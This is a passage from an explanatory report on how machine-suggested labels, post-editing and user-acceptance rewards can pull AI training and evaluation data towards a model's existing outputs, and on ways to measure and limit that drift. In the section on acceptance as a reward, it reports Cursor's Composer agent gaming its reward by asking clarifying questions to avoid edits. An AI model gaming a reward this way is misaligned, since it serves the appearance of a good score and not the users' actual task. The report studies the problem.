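One experiment tested this on images of animals and vehicles, half of them dogs. After 90 rounds, the share of images that the model labeled as dogs had risen by 0.3 percentage points when half of the new labels came from the machine, and by 0.8 points when 80% did. Accuracy rose by 2.4 and 1.6 points, respectively, because the dataset had grown tenfold. A team that tracked only accuracy would probably be happy with either result and would miss the growing bias.

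In a second test, the model described what people in photographs were doing and whether they were male or female. For activities in which about 70% of the people were labeled "female", the first model already predicted "female" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, that rose to 95% when half the labels were machine labels and 97% when 80% were. Predictions for mostly male activities became more male. Most of the exaggeration came from training the first model, which added 20 points before any feedback. The loop added another 5 to 7.

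Unlike reviewed machine labels, the human labels in these experiments were independent of the model. A team that counted all its reviewed labels as human would therefore greatly overestimate m, and so underestimate how far the bias could grow.

### Corrections of an older model

The error formula also assumes that people review each new model's output. Translation companies often can't afford this review and instead train new systems on corrections people made to the output of older ones. In *StalePO*, Dhaipule, Kharbanda and colleagues (2026) studied this practice at Amazon. They wanted to improve a newer and better model, GPT-OSS 120B, using editors' corrections to older systems' translations from English into Hindi and Turkish.

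The edits stayed close to the old system's output, which the editors had started from. Of 24,220 edited Hindi segments, 55.3% were closer to that output than to the new model's, 23.7% were closer to the new model's, and the rest were equally close to both. Many of the old system's word choices survived in text that the company was treating as human feedback, though closeness alone doesn't make an edit bad.

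Ordinary preference training on these edits produced no clear gain. The researchers used *direct preference optimization* (DPO) to train the model to favour the edited translation over the unedited one. They measured the share of segments that passed all seven of their quality checks, as judged by Claude Sonnet 4.5. After DPO, this share fell by 0.4 percentage points for Hindi and 0.2 for Turkish, both well within the variation between runs. For Hindi, training the model to imitate the edits directly raised the share by 1.8 points.

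Dhaipule and colleagues argue that the edited translation was the better of the pair but often worse than what the new model could already write. DPO teaches the model only how to rank the two translations, and may make it more likely to produce the edited version even when it could write a better one.

The old edits still contained useful information about what to avoid. The researchers' method, StalePO, tends to make the model less likely to produce either old translation, especially the unedited one, while keeping it close to its original behaviour. It raised the share of segments that passed by 14.9 points for Hindi and 4.6 for Turkish. Professional translators checked part of the Hindi output and found a similar gain of 13.8 points. But the share of Hindi segments that passed the accuracy check fell by 5.4 points, or 3.5 according to the translators.

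Old corrections may be even more misleading as a test than as training data. Companies often score a translation system by comparing its output with a reference translation. BLEU, a common score, measures how many short word sequences the two share, so higher is better. The edit rate works like HTER, so lower is better. The table shows the results of using the old Hindi edits as the reference.

| Version of the new model | Change in share passing all checks | BLEU | Edit rate |
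|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 37.4 | 51.6 |
| DPO | −0.4 points | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Imitation of the old edits | +1.8 points | 45.8 | 50.2 |
| StalePO | +14.9 points | 36.4 | 53.5 |

Anyone who relied on BLEU would have chosen the version that imitated the old edits and rejected StalePO as worse than no training at all. This is partly because the company's style guide asks for a Hindi spelling of the English word "enter", but the old edits use the formal Hindi word "darj", so a translation that follows the guide loses points.

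The ranking was only partly reversed. A simpler version of StalePO came second on both the quality checks and BLEU, although it had the worst edit rate. Still, this is the same kind of error as in the parsing experiment, where each parser scored higher on data that people had corrected from its own output. Here the old system's wording raises the score of whichever new version resembles it most.

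References that people translate from scratch can cause a milder version of the problem. Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020) found in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* that scoring against ordinary human translations favours systems that share their style, which tends to follow the source language closely. They asked linguists to paraphrase one set of German reference translations as much as possible, then scored 22 translation systems against both versions. The rankings based on the paraphrases were slightly closer to those of human raters, with a correlation of 0.91 instead of 0.88, even though people had judged the paraphrases to be less accurate translations.

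## Do alignment targets move towards what the model already believes?

Alignment data can move towards a model's existing answers even if nobody changes their mind, because reviewers sometimes leave a machine label in place that they would not have chosen. Developers describe several training methods in which this could happen. There is much less evidence that the reviewers' own standards then shift towards the model's answers, and most of it comes from mathematical models or experiments on other tasks.

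The usual way to train a language model on human judgement is *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the *reward model*, learns to score answers so that the scores predict people's choices. Under the common Bradley–Terry formula, the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)),

where a and b are the two scores. An answer that scores one point higher should win about 73% of the time. Developers then train the language model to write answers with high scores, so a systematic error in people's choices can affect answers that no person ever reviewed.

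### Choosing between two answers

A plain comparison has no pre-filled preference. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, give the example of ChatGPT's comparison mode, which occasionally shows users two answers so they can pick the better one. A user who doesn't pick produces no label, so this is not an accept-unless-corrected workflow.

Some users will click without reading. Cai and Li model this as

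P(user picks A) = 1/2 + η(p − 1/2),

where p is the share of all people who would prefer A and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. A user with η = 0 is tossing a coin. Careless choices of this kind weaken the data but do not favour either answer.

Inattentive annotators would do more damage if a machine had already selected an answer. Suppose 60% of annotators are not paying attention and the rest always choose the better answer. In a plain comparison, the inattentive annotators choose at random, so the better answer gets 70% of the votes. If the machine has selected the worse answer and the inattentive annotators leave it selected, the better answer gets only 40%, and a majority vote picks the worse one.

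The model still influences a plain comparison, because it wrote the options. If both answers share a fault, choosing between them does not record it. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a public set of preference labels, reduces this risk by drawing answers from 17 models and having at least three people judge each pair independently. Annotators could also mark that neither answer was valid. But the developers left pairs with any such mark out of the reward model's training, so the reward model did not learn from these objections.

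### Editing the better answer

In Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), annotators held conversations in which two different models answered each turn. They chose the better answer and rated how much better it was on a four-level scale. Meta then encouraged them to improve the chosen answer, either by editing it or by telling the model what to change. For some prompts this gave three ranked answers, with the edited one first, the chosen one second and the rejected one last. Meta trained the model in six rounds and collected new preferences in each.

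Editing the chosen answer is a form of post-editing, but training on rankings limits the effect of what the annotator leaves unchanged. Suppose the chosen answer has a clumsy opening and a wrong date, and the annotator fixes only the opening. Both versions contain the wrong date, so ranking one above the other gives the reward model no information about the date. But if the rejected answer had the right date, the ranking places a wrong date above a right one. A model trained to imitate the edited answer would learn the wrong date directly.

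Some faults are easier to see across a dataset than in a single example. In the early rounds, Meta found too many emojis and exclamation marks in its data, and it also had to reduce the number of apologies. Annotators would have had little reason to correct any single apology, as with lost word variety in translations.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar process for the characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Over 15 versions of the model, annotators ranked pairs of replies, answered questions about them and rewrote poor ones. They did not need to rewrite an adequate reply, even if they would have written it differently.

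Meta changed the questions it asked its annotators over time, partly in response to failures that developers had noticed. Such changes can move the standard away from the model's existing tendencies. Throughout, Meta asked whether a reply was an unnecessary refusal and whether it used a repetitive template, which were the model's most common faults.

### Proposed preferences and written guidelines

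A machine can also propose the preference or the rules for deciding it. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million existing preference pairs to train reward models. Over 99% of the pairs contained machine-written prompts or answers. For pairs that people would check, language models first wrote a description of what a good answer needed and a guideline for choosing between the two answers. Fewer than 20 trained annotators then verified or corrected the preferences, spending 10 seconds to 5 minutes on each pair.

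Annotators could consult search engines and language models but were not allowed to rely entirely on a language model. For factual questions, a language model often labelled each of the two answers correct or incorrect before the annotator saw them. If it labelled only one correct, this amounted to a proposed preference. The proposal did not take effect by default, because annotators still had to give a final judgement.

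Liu and colleagues tested how much this help mattered by training reward models on labels from three set-ups. The scores are averages over several tests of reward models.

| Information available to annotators | Average score |
|---|---|
| No new labels (starting model) | 71.0 |
| Conversation and two answers only | 71.4 |
| Also machine-written descriptions and guidelines | 72.1 |
| Full procedure, with search engines and language models | 74.2 |

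The full procedure clearly produced more useful labels. The benefit of the guidelines alone is less certain, because the same annotators labelled a different set of pairs in each set-up, and those sets differed by up to 0.6 points before the experiment. Also, only some of the tests have answers that a program can verify, and one consists of preferences that GPT-4 proposed and people checked.

The score rose by 2.3 points when people filtered the new pairs, but by only 0.1 when language models filtered them without human guidance. Such a large difference would be unlikely if the people had been approving whatever the machines proposed.

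Most of the pairs never reached a person. After the first stage, an existing label could stand without a new check if the current reward model gave it a probability above 50%. For the rest, other language models chose the label, using similar human-labelled examples as a guide. Liu and colleagues also trained a separate reward model only on human-verified labels and used it as a further filter. This should catch some errors, but not those that the original labels share with both reward models.

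The guidelines are a clearer case of people approving a standard a machine drafted. In a check of 500 items, people gave the guidelines an average of 4.0 out of 5 and the descriptions of a good answer 4.5. These ratings show that people found the drafts acceptable, but they might have written different ones themselves. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that fixed guidelines make labels more consistent but reduce flexibility, and may not fully capture minority preferences.

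Written criteria can also change as people study a model's output. GitHub uses a large language model to grade the edits that Copilot suggests during training, and updates the grading criteria after analysing the suggestions. These updates resemble the criteria drift that Shankar and colleagues saw among developers, and could make the criteria stricter or more lenient.

### Acceptance as a reward

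Some companies train models directly on what users accept. Cursor, which makes a code editor, does this with its Tab model, whose suggestions programmers accept by pressing the Tab key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward, which is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for staying silent. If programmers accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

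0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

The model therefore does best by showing suggestions that have at least a 25% chance of acceptance.

The code's correctness affects this reward only through p. Suppose programmers accept a plausible suggestion with a hidden bug 60% of the time and a correct but unfamiliar one 40% of the time. The expected rewards are 0.35 and 0.15, so training favours the buggy suggestion. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. That is probably an improvement for programmers, but it does not show how much better the accepted code was.

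If a company also rewarded a model when its code stayed in the file, a user who did nothing would be counted as approving the code. GitHub's *The road to better completions* lists accepted and retained characters among the measures GitHub uses to evaluate new Copilot models, and its *Copilot code completion now uses the GPT-4.1 Copilot model* (2025) reports that the company refined a model with reinforcement learning based on user feedback. Neither establishes that GitHub rewards models for retained code.

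Cursor also trains Composer, its coding agent, on users' responses. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report that the company can release a new version as often as every five hours. In one comparison, edits from the newly trained agent were 2.28% more likely to stay in the codebase. The researchers present this increase as a result of the training and do not describe it as the reward.

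Composer also learned ways to earn rewards without doing better work. At one point it asked users clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward did not penalise it for code it had not written. The developers noticed that it was editing less and changed the reward. If the model had instead learned to write errors that users tend to leave in place, the problem might have been harder to spot, because the usual measures would have improved.

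Meta has experimented with a signal that counts silence against a reply instead of in its favor. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict whether a user would add a "Love" reaction to a reply. Users do this for about 0.1% of messages, and every message without one counted as a negative example. The chatbot trained most heavily on this signal received 28% more Love reactions, but its helpfulness scores fell and its tone became more bubbly. Heavy training could also produce repetitive farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Active feedback can therefore distort a model's behavior too, but it does not reward a reply merely because nobody objected.

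### A standard that moves

A simple example shows how a target could shift without the edits showing it. Suppose a reviewer's standard is 0 on some scale, a model's output is 10, and the reviewer corrects only outputs more than 4 points from the standard. The reviewer edits the output but stops at 4, where it becomes good enough. The next model learns to output 4, which the reviewer accepts. The 4-point gap remains in every later round, even if the reviewer's standard never changes.

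Now suppose the standard also moves 10% of the way towards the model's output in each round.

| Round | Model's output | Label after review | Reviewer's standard afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1.30 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 1.57 |
| 10 | 4 | 4 | 2.84 |
| 20 | 4 | 4 | 3.59 |

After round n, the standard is 4 − 3 × 0.9ⁿ⁻¹, which approaches 4. The reviewer and the model then agree, but the only edit in the log is from the first round. Someone reading it would see a model that improved quickly and then needed no further correction.

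A reviewer whose standard has moved could later accept outputs they would once have corrected. With a standard of 0, they would edit any output above 4, but with a standard of 4, they would accept anything up to 8, including a 7 from a later model.

This result depends mainly on two assumptions. One is that the reviewer stops editing at the threshold. If the reviewer had corrected the first output all the way to 0, the next model would output 0, and the standard would drift back from 1 towards 0. People sometimes correct only partway, as the Greek teachers seem to have done with marks, but they may also fix an error completely once they decide to edit.

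The other assumption is the 10% shift, which has to persist and accumulate over many rounds. Experiments that lasted minutes do not measure the shift in annotators who work with a model for months.

### The lock-in hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue more broadly in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that a language model and its whole population of users can become confident in something false. The model learns from people's beliefs, and people learn from the model's answers. If each side treats the other's belief as independent evidence, they count the same evidence repeatedly.

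In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 people try to estimate an unknown number. Each person keeps making new measurements, which are accurate on average but noisy. The AI combines everyone's beliefs and tells each person the result, which the person then combines with their own measurements. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂. Qiu and colleagues prove that beliefs lock in when

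(N − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

Following one unit of confidence around the loop makes the condition easier to understand. If there are 100 people and both weights are 0.2, each person takes 0.2 units from the AI, and the AI takes back a fifth of that, or 0.04 units, from each person. In total, the AI gets back 4 units for the 1 it sent out, although nobody has learned anything new. If both weights were 0.05, it would get back only 0.25 units.

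New measurements add roughly the same amount of evidence in each round, while the repeated evidence keeps multiplying, so after enough rounds the measurements have almost no effect. In simulations, beliefs approached the truth when the product was 0.9 and settled on a false value when it was 1.1.

Qiu and colleagues point out that trust usually falls as a group grows, because people give one member of a large group less weight than a friend. So even a system with millions of users may not meet the condition. They also mention fact-checking and sources of model ability that do not depend on people, both of which could pull beliefs back towards the truth.

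The proof shows that beliefs will miss the true value, but not by how much. If many people make good independent measurements at the start, their beliefs could lock in quite close to the true value. A shared bias at the start would be more worrying, because averaging over more people would not remove it.

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop with language models. One hundred copies of GPT-4.1-Nano played people with opinions from a Reddit debating forum, and another copy played an authority that could see all their opinions. After 200 rounds on each of four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations, the opinions had converged near one end of the scale. This is weak evidence about people, because the researchers told the agents how much to trust the authority, gave them no new evidence, and used the same small model for every part.

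Qiu and colleagues' evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a set of 837,989 conversations on a website that gave access to ChatGPT. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Over the year, variety on these subjects fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users, although variety across all subjects fell for both groups. They suggest that some increases may come from people learning to use the models in more ways.

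They also looked for sudden changes when the website switched to a new version of a model. On their main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards at all three switches they could study. Among the most active 1% of users, all six versions of the analysis pointed towards a loss of variety, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and do not yet know why the drops happened. A new version might be useful for different tasks. Even if the new version did change what people wrote, that would show only that the model influenced its users. A loop also requires the model to have learned the relevant ideas from users like them. People may also write about fewer subjects without coming to hold more similar beliefs.

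### Experiments on preference labels

The most direct test would show annotators a suggested preference and compare their choices with those of people who saw no suggestion. An experiment in Wu's *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) comes fairly close. Fifty people chose the better of two AI answers and then explained their choice. In a fifth of the trials, the explanation page presented the answer they had rejected as the one they had chosen.

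People failed to notice 91% of the swaps. One participant chose an answer that connected the name "morning star" with the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the other answer as specific and accurate, although it described Lucifer as a planet.

The swap differs from a suggested label because the explanation page showed only one answer, and someone who could still see both might have noticed the mistake. Some people may also have noticed without objecting, since 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps. Still, the experiment shows that people will defend a preference that is not their own, which is a poor sign for any workflow that relies on reviewers to object.

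Wu cites earlier experiments in which people who had unknowingly accepted a swapped preference between faces carried it into later choices, and in which secretly reversing people's political answers shifted their voting intentions. These effects are closer to a change of standard, though a person with no strong view of two unfamiliar faces may be easier to influence than an annotator with clear guidelines.

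The way developers collect preferences can also change those preferences. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) found that interface design and other interventions can bring people's choices closer to a preference model that researchers chose. A preference model here is a mathematical rule for how people choose between options, so the study did not test whether people adopt a language model's opinions.

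When Schroeder and colleagues showed people GPT-4's suggested themes, their labels moved strongly towards GPT-4's. It seems reasonable to expect suggested preferences to have a similar effect, especially when two answers are almost equally good. It is a further inference that the annotators' own standards would also change and that this change would carry through to later models.

Wu also found that swapping 10% of the labels at random reduced a reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, so a team might not notice. Swaps did much more damage in pairs whose answers were hardest to tell apart, which is probably also where annotators would defer most. Meta's procedure for Llama 3 gives some protection against this because it discarded pairs in which the annotator found one answer only slightly or marginally better.

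### Improvement or deference?

Labels that move towards a model's answers may be becoming more accurate. Annotators make mistakes, and a model with a search engine may answer a factual question more accurately than they do. Liu and colleagues' comparison shows how hard it can be to tell improvement from deference to the model. They had some of their human-verified pairs relabelled in four ways and measured how often the new labels matched the verified ones.

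| Method of relabelling | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models and people | 87% | 77% |
| Language models and people, with similar verified examples | 93% | 84% |

People did worse alone than with language models on objective pairs, most of which involved facts, mathematics or code. Human error could plausibly explain this, since the people who produced the verified labels could look things up and run code. But they could also consult language models, so the verified labels may be biased towards the models' answers. On subjective pairs, working with language models made almost no difference until the process also used verified examples. Those examples came from the same set as the verified labels, so using them would naturally increase agreement with those labels.

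Human preferences also don't provide a fixed baseline for measuring drift. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often make up a preference when asked for one. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from the data, the majority verdict on harm changed for 18.6% of prompts. In Wu's experiment, participants agreed with a well-known dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

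Tasks with checkable answers offer the best protection against a shared mistake. Meta found that training its largest Llama 3 model on its own code did not help and could make it worse. Meta then ran the code through automatic checks and tests and trained only on examples that passed. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first, but the model corrected them after seeing the check and test results.

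Even these checks were not fully independent of the model, which wrote both the code and the tests and could change either after a failure. A crash provides evidence from outside the model, but a test that expects the wrong answer does not. Many qualities people want from an assistant, such as tact or fairness, can't be checked by anything like running code.

New reviewers also slow the movement. Suppose that in the moving-standard example, a tenth of the reviewers leave after each round and their replacements start with a standard of 0. The average standard would settle at about 1.9 instead of approaching 4. But the model's output would stay at 4, because a new reviewer with the same threshold would accept it too. New reviewers who already use chatbots every day, or who train on examples that earlier reviewers accepted, may not start at 0.

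Developers can also select annotators by their own standard. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF. One criterion was that candidates agree with the researchers at least 75% of the time. This ties the labels to the researchers' judgement, which helps if that judgement does not depend on the model. But the researchers also read a lot of model output, and the rule would exclude annotators who disagreed with them for good reasons.

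The wording of a written principle stays the same until somebody changes it, so a later reviewer can apply the original text to old and new answers and see whether earlier decisions still look right. But people still have to interpret the wording. If a rule says answers should be "helpful", annotators could gradually come to think of a helpful answer as the kind the model usually gives, without any change to the rule. A rule that a summary must mention any refund the customer asked for leaves much less room for this.

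## How can the drift be measured and limited?

A team can measure how much a displayed machine label influences its reviewers by hiding the label on some items. It has to choose those items at random, because a difference between the two groups might otherwise come from the items themselves. Then

influence of showing = share of final labels that match the model when shown − share that match when hidden.

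Akter, Hunter and colleagues ran a test of this kind in *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research* (2025). Six analysts assigned topics to passages from 12 school improvement plans, seeing a language model's suggestions for some plans but not others. Their labels matched the model's 73.4% of the time with suggestions and 54.6% without, so the suggestions raised agreement by about 19 percentage points. The sample is too small for a precise estimate.

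A larger workflow can do better. Suppose a team hides the label on 1,000 of 10,000 items, and final labels match the model on 90% of the shown items and 80% of the hidden ones. The influence is 10 points, with a standard error of

√(0.9 × 0.1/9,000 + 0.8 × 0.2/1,000) = 0.013,

or 1.3 points. The real uncertainty is larger if only a few people do the work, since one unusually deferential reviewer can affect thousands of labels. The difference also doesn't show whether the influence is harmful. For that, an expert has to score some labels from both groups without knowing which is which.

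Some tools show a label only when the model's confidence reaches a threshold. Comparing people's answers just above and just below that threshold gives a rough measure of the label's influence, without hiding any labels the tool would normally show. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 radiologists checked X-rays of animals for 33 possible findings, and an AI flagged each finding for which its confidence was at least 0.6. Radiologists who saw the flags from the start reported 48% of the findings just above this threshold and 20% of those just below it. The AI's confidence was almost the same for both groups, so the flag probably explains much of the gap.

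Seeing the flags first may not explain the whole gap. Other radiologists made a diagnosis before they saw the flags, and they reported 40% and 25%. They then switched to the AI's answer on only about 4% of flagged findings. Part of the gap must therefore have another cause, such as chance or a difference between the findings. Hiding flags at random avoids this problem.

### Repeating a blind test

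Hiding the machine label on randomly chosen items measures how much seeing it immediately influences reviewers, but the result can hide a change in their standard. Suppose reviewers' labels at first match the model's on 90% of items where its label is shown and 80% where it is hidden. A year later, the figures are 90% and 87%. The gap has fallen from 10 points to 3, so the reviewers may look more independent, but their own standard could have moved towards the model's. The model may also have improved.

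To measure drift in reviewers' standards, the team can have them label a fixed set of items every few months without seeing the model's labels. Agreement with the current model could rise just because the model changed, so the team should compare the reviewers' answers with a stored copy of the model's original labels. It should also keep the set out of training and team discussions.

In each round, new annotators who have never worked with the model should label the same set of items. If their answers stay the same from round to round while the experienced reviewers' answers move towards the model's, something about doing the job is causing the shift. If the newcomers' answers move too, the guidelines or the training may have changed, or people may be bringing habits from chatbots they use elsewhere. Finding out whether the reviewers shifted because they saw machine labels or because they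 had more practice still requires a group that does the same work without machine labels.

The test is fairly time-consuming. If a reviewer changes 15% of their answers between rounds for no particular reason, a set of 400 items is enough to detect a net shift of about four percentage points. At a minute per item, each round takes that reviewer almost seven hours. Five reviewers could instead label 80 items each, which would reveal a shift in their average but probably not in any one person's standard.

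### Planting errors

A team that plants wrong labels among the real ones can estimate the undercorrection rate, because it knows which labels are wrong. If reviewers fix 70 of 100 planted errors, the estimated undercorrection rate is 30%, with a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points. The team can measure overcorrection in the same way, by counting how often reviewers change labels that experts have confirmed as right.

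The estimate is accurate only to the extent that the planted errors resemble the model's own. In the emissions experiment, people caught 82% of spelling errors but only 31% of misapplied definitions. Suppose that 80% of a team's planted errors are spelling errors, because they are easy to invent, and 20% are misapplied definitions, while the model's real errors have the reverse proportions. The team would measure a catch rate of 72% when the true rate was 41%. A sentence that ends in nonsense about squirrels is a reasonable attention check, but someone who catches it may still miss a subtle mistranslation.

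The best errors to plant are probably the same model's past mistakes that reviewers accepted and blind labelling later revealed. The team can show these to people who haven't seen them. But the set will leave out errors nobody has found yet.

Planted errors should also be rare. If the model is wrong on 1% of items and the team plants errors in another 5%, errors become about six times as common, and reviewers may become more alert. At a planting rate of 1%, though, reviewers must review 10,000 items before the team has results on 100 planted errors. The team must remove the planted labels before anyone uses the data.

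### Correcting an average with a small blind sample

A small set of blind labels can correct an estimate from a much larger set of machine labels. Suppose a model marks 30% of 100,000 comments as harmful. On another 1,000 comments, drawn at random from the same source, it marks 31%, while blind annotators mark 24%. The model's rate seems to be 7 percentage points too high, so the corrected estimate is 30 − 7 = 23%.

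Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, develop this idea into a general method. Let f be the model's label and Y the blind label, each equal to 1 for "harmful" and 0 otherwise. The estimate is

average of f over the 100,000 comments − average of (f − Y) over the 1,000.

Survey statisticians have long known this formula as the difference estimator. It works with any model, however biased, as long as the sample is random and the blind labels represent the standard that the team cares about. If n is the number of blind labels and N the number of machine labels, the standard error is

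√(variance of (f − Y)/n + variance of f/N).

The figures of 31% and 24% are not enough to calculate this, because the model and the annotators can disagree in both directions. Suppose that only the model calls 10% of the sampled comments harmful, and only the annotators call another 3% harmful. The variance of f − Y is then 0.13 − 0.07², or about 0.125, and the standard error is

√(0.125/1,000 + 0.21/100,000) = 0.011.

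The standard error is 1.1 points, which gives a 95% interval from about 21% to 25%. The 1,000 blind labels alone would have given an estimate of 24% with a standard error of 1.4 points, so the machine labels helped only modestly. If the model and annotators had disagreed on 25% of comments, with the same 7-point gap, the standard error would have been 1.6 points, and the team would have done better using only the blind labels.

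*PPI++* (2023) handles this by adjusting how much weight the machine labels get. In the example, the best weight is about 0.63, which makes the estimate 24% + 0.63 × (30% − 31%) = 23.4% and lowers the standard error to 1.0 point. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) applies the same estimator to human evaluation and notes that it stays unbiased for any fixed weight.

*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives a simple rule for planning how many blind labels to collect. When machine labels are plentiful, using them reduces the number of blind labels needed by a fraction of roughly R², the squared correlation between machine and blind labels. R² is 0.47 here, so 1,000 blind labels combined with machine labels give about the same precision as 1,900 blind labels alone.

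The model must not have learned from the same 1,000 labels, or it will seem to make fewer errors than it does. Teams with few labels may need them for both training and testing. In *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2023) do this by training several versions of the model and testing each on labels left out of its training.

All of these methods correct an average and leave the individual labels unchanged. About 30,000 of the 100,000 comments are still labeled "harmful", and the calculation doesn't show which of those labels are wrong. A model trained on these labels would learn the same errors. The correction may also be wrong for part of the data, since a model that overestimates the share of harmful comments by 7 points overall could overestimate it by 15 points for one dialect and be accurate for another.

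### Judging before seeing the label

The most obvious way to limit a label's influence is to ask reviewers for their own answer first. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and two similar designs with 199 people. They looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI picked the wrong ingredient a quarter of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation at once. Others had to do one of three things before seeing the suggestion: give their own answer, wait 30 seconds or click a button.

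| | Suggestion shown at once | Answer first, wait or click | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Chose the right ingredient overall | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The delayed designs helped people resist wrong suggestions, but people without any AI still did much better on the meals where the AI was wrong. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so people must have lost almost as much accuracy when the AI was right as they gained when it was wrong. By a rough calculation, their accuracy when the AI was right fell from 72% to 67%. The three delayed designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the result does not show that answering first works better than the other two. People also found these designs more complex.

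People who judge a case before seeing the machine's answer may still abandon a correct judgment once they see it. In an experiment by Agudo and colleagues, people who judged defendants before seeing a wrong AI assessment were right 66% of the time. After they saw it, 43% of their final decisions were right, compared with 34% for people who saw the assessment first, a difference that could be due to chance. Most people did not adopt the AI's answer. Nearly half of each group instead chose "medium" probability of guilt, which was wrong too. A larger second experiment also found no clear difference in final decisions.

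The radiologists in *Who Goes First?* changed their judgements much less often. Those who diagnosed before seeing the AI's flags revised only 70 of 10,560 judgements. They reported 65% of the findings that the AI flagged, compared with 71% for those who saw the flags at once. Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, and their accuracy was almost the same, at 90% and 91%. So judging first reduced the AI's influence without clearly taking longer, but it did not make the diagnoses more accurate.

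Confidence may explain some of the difference between the studies. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which people's first answers differed from an AI's. They switched to the AI's answer 82% of the time when they were least confident and 36% when they were most confident. This analysis was unplanned and included only 27 people. An experienced radiologist is presumably more confident in a first answer than a layperson weighing witness statements.

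Writing an answer first doesn't necessarily help with longer texts. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2024), 34 employees of a large company wrote training data for a chatbot that answers personnel questions. In half of the tasks, the AI's draft contained invented information, which clearly lowered the quality of the finished answers. Neither writing an answer first nor two other designs significantly reduced this effect. Some people added the AI's wrong text to their own correct answer, even when the two conflicted. But people used only 13% of the faulty drafts, which left limited room for improvement.

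These results suggest that teams should save the first judgement as a separate label instead of letting the final decision overwrite it, because the first judgement is still a blind label even if the reviewer later changes their answer. *WhoSaidIt* used the machine's labels mainly to find disagreements, which an expert then settled. This caught some human omissions. For example, annotators had failed to apply the vegetarian food label to an Italian comment saying that a dish didn't look vegetarian.

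### Questions, alternatives and easier corrections

The evidence for asking reviewers to think harder is weaker than the evidence for asking them to answer first. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts, some with planted errors. Some participants answered questions about the plan's assumptions, some about what would happen if a step changed, some both, and some neither. No set of questions reduced overreliance significantly more than asking none, although the questions about assumptions did better than the what-if questions and the abstract describes them as the most effective. In a further analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group was less accurate than the group with no questions.

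Showing the model's confidence has also had mixed results. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that it led people to follow the AI more when the AI was right and less when it was wrong. Buçinca and colleagues found that a message shown when the AI was unsure did no better than an explanation alone.

Showing labels from two models could help in a similar way, because when the labels disagree, the reviewer knows that at least one is wrong. In the parsing experiment, many of the worst approvals were of labels that only one parser had proposed, so a second label would have flagged them. If both models make the same error, the reviewer would see no disagreement and might find the wrong label more convincing. A longer list of alternatives has a similar weakness, which appeared in the clinicians' results when the right entry was missing from their list.

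Requiring a click for each approval lets the team tell an approved label from one that nobody reached. But the students in the parsing experiment had to approve every word, and their labels still moved towards the parser's.

Making corrections easier should lower the correction threshold, but in the emissions experiment, people who didn't have to type a new figure also rejected more correct figures. Making it easier to check for errors is more promising, because it can help reviewers tell right from wrong. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes earlier work in which people relied on an AI less when checking its answer took less effort than solving the task. In the emissions task, for example, the screen could have shown the relevant definition next to the figure instead of at the bottom of the page.

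### Reviewers, warnings and pay

Choosing reviewers who know the subject probably helps, but it doesn't remove the influence of a wrong label. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, tutors were wrong in 66% of the cases where the AI's label was wrong, compared with 75.5% for crowdworkers. The two groups did not differ significantly without AI suggestions, so the tutors may have been harder to sway rather than better at the task. Schroeder and colleagues leave open whether experts would be less anchored than the crowdworkers they studied. Experts also cost more, and a team may get more from them by having them settle disagreements instead of reviewing every item.

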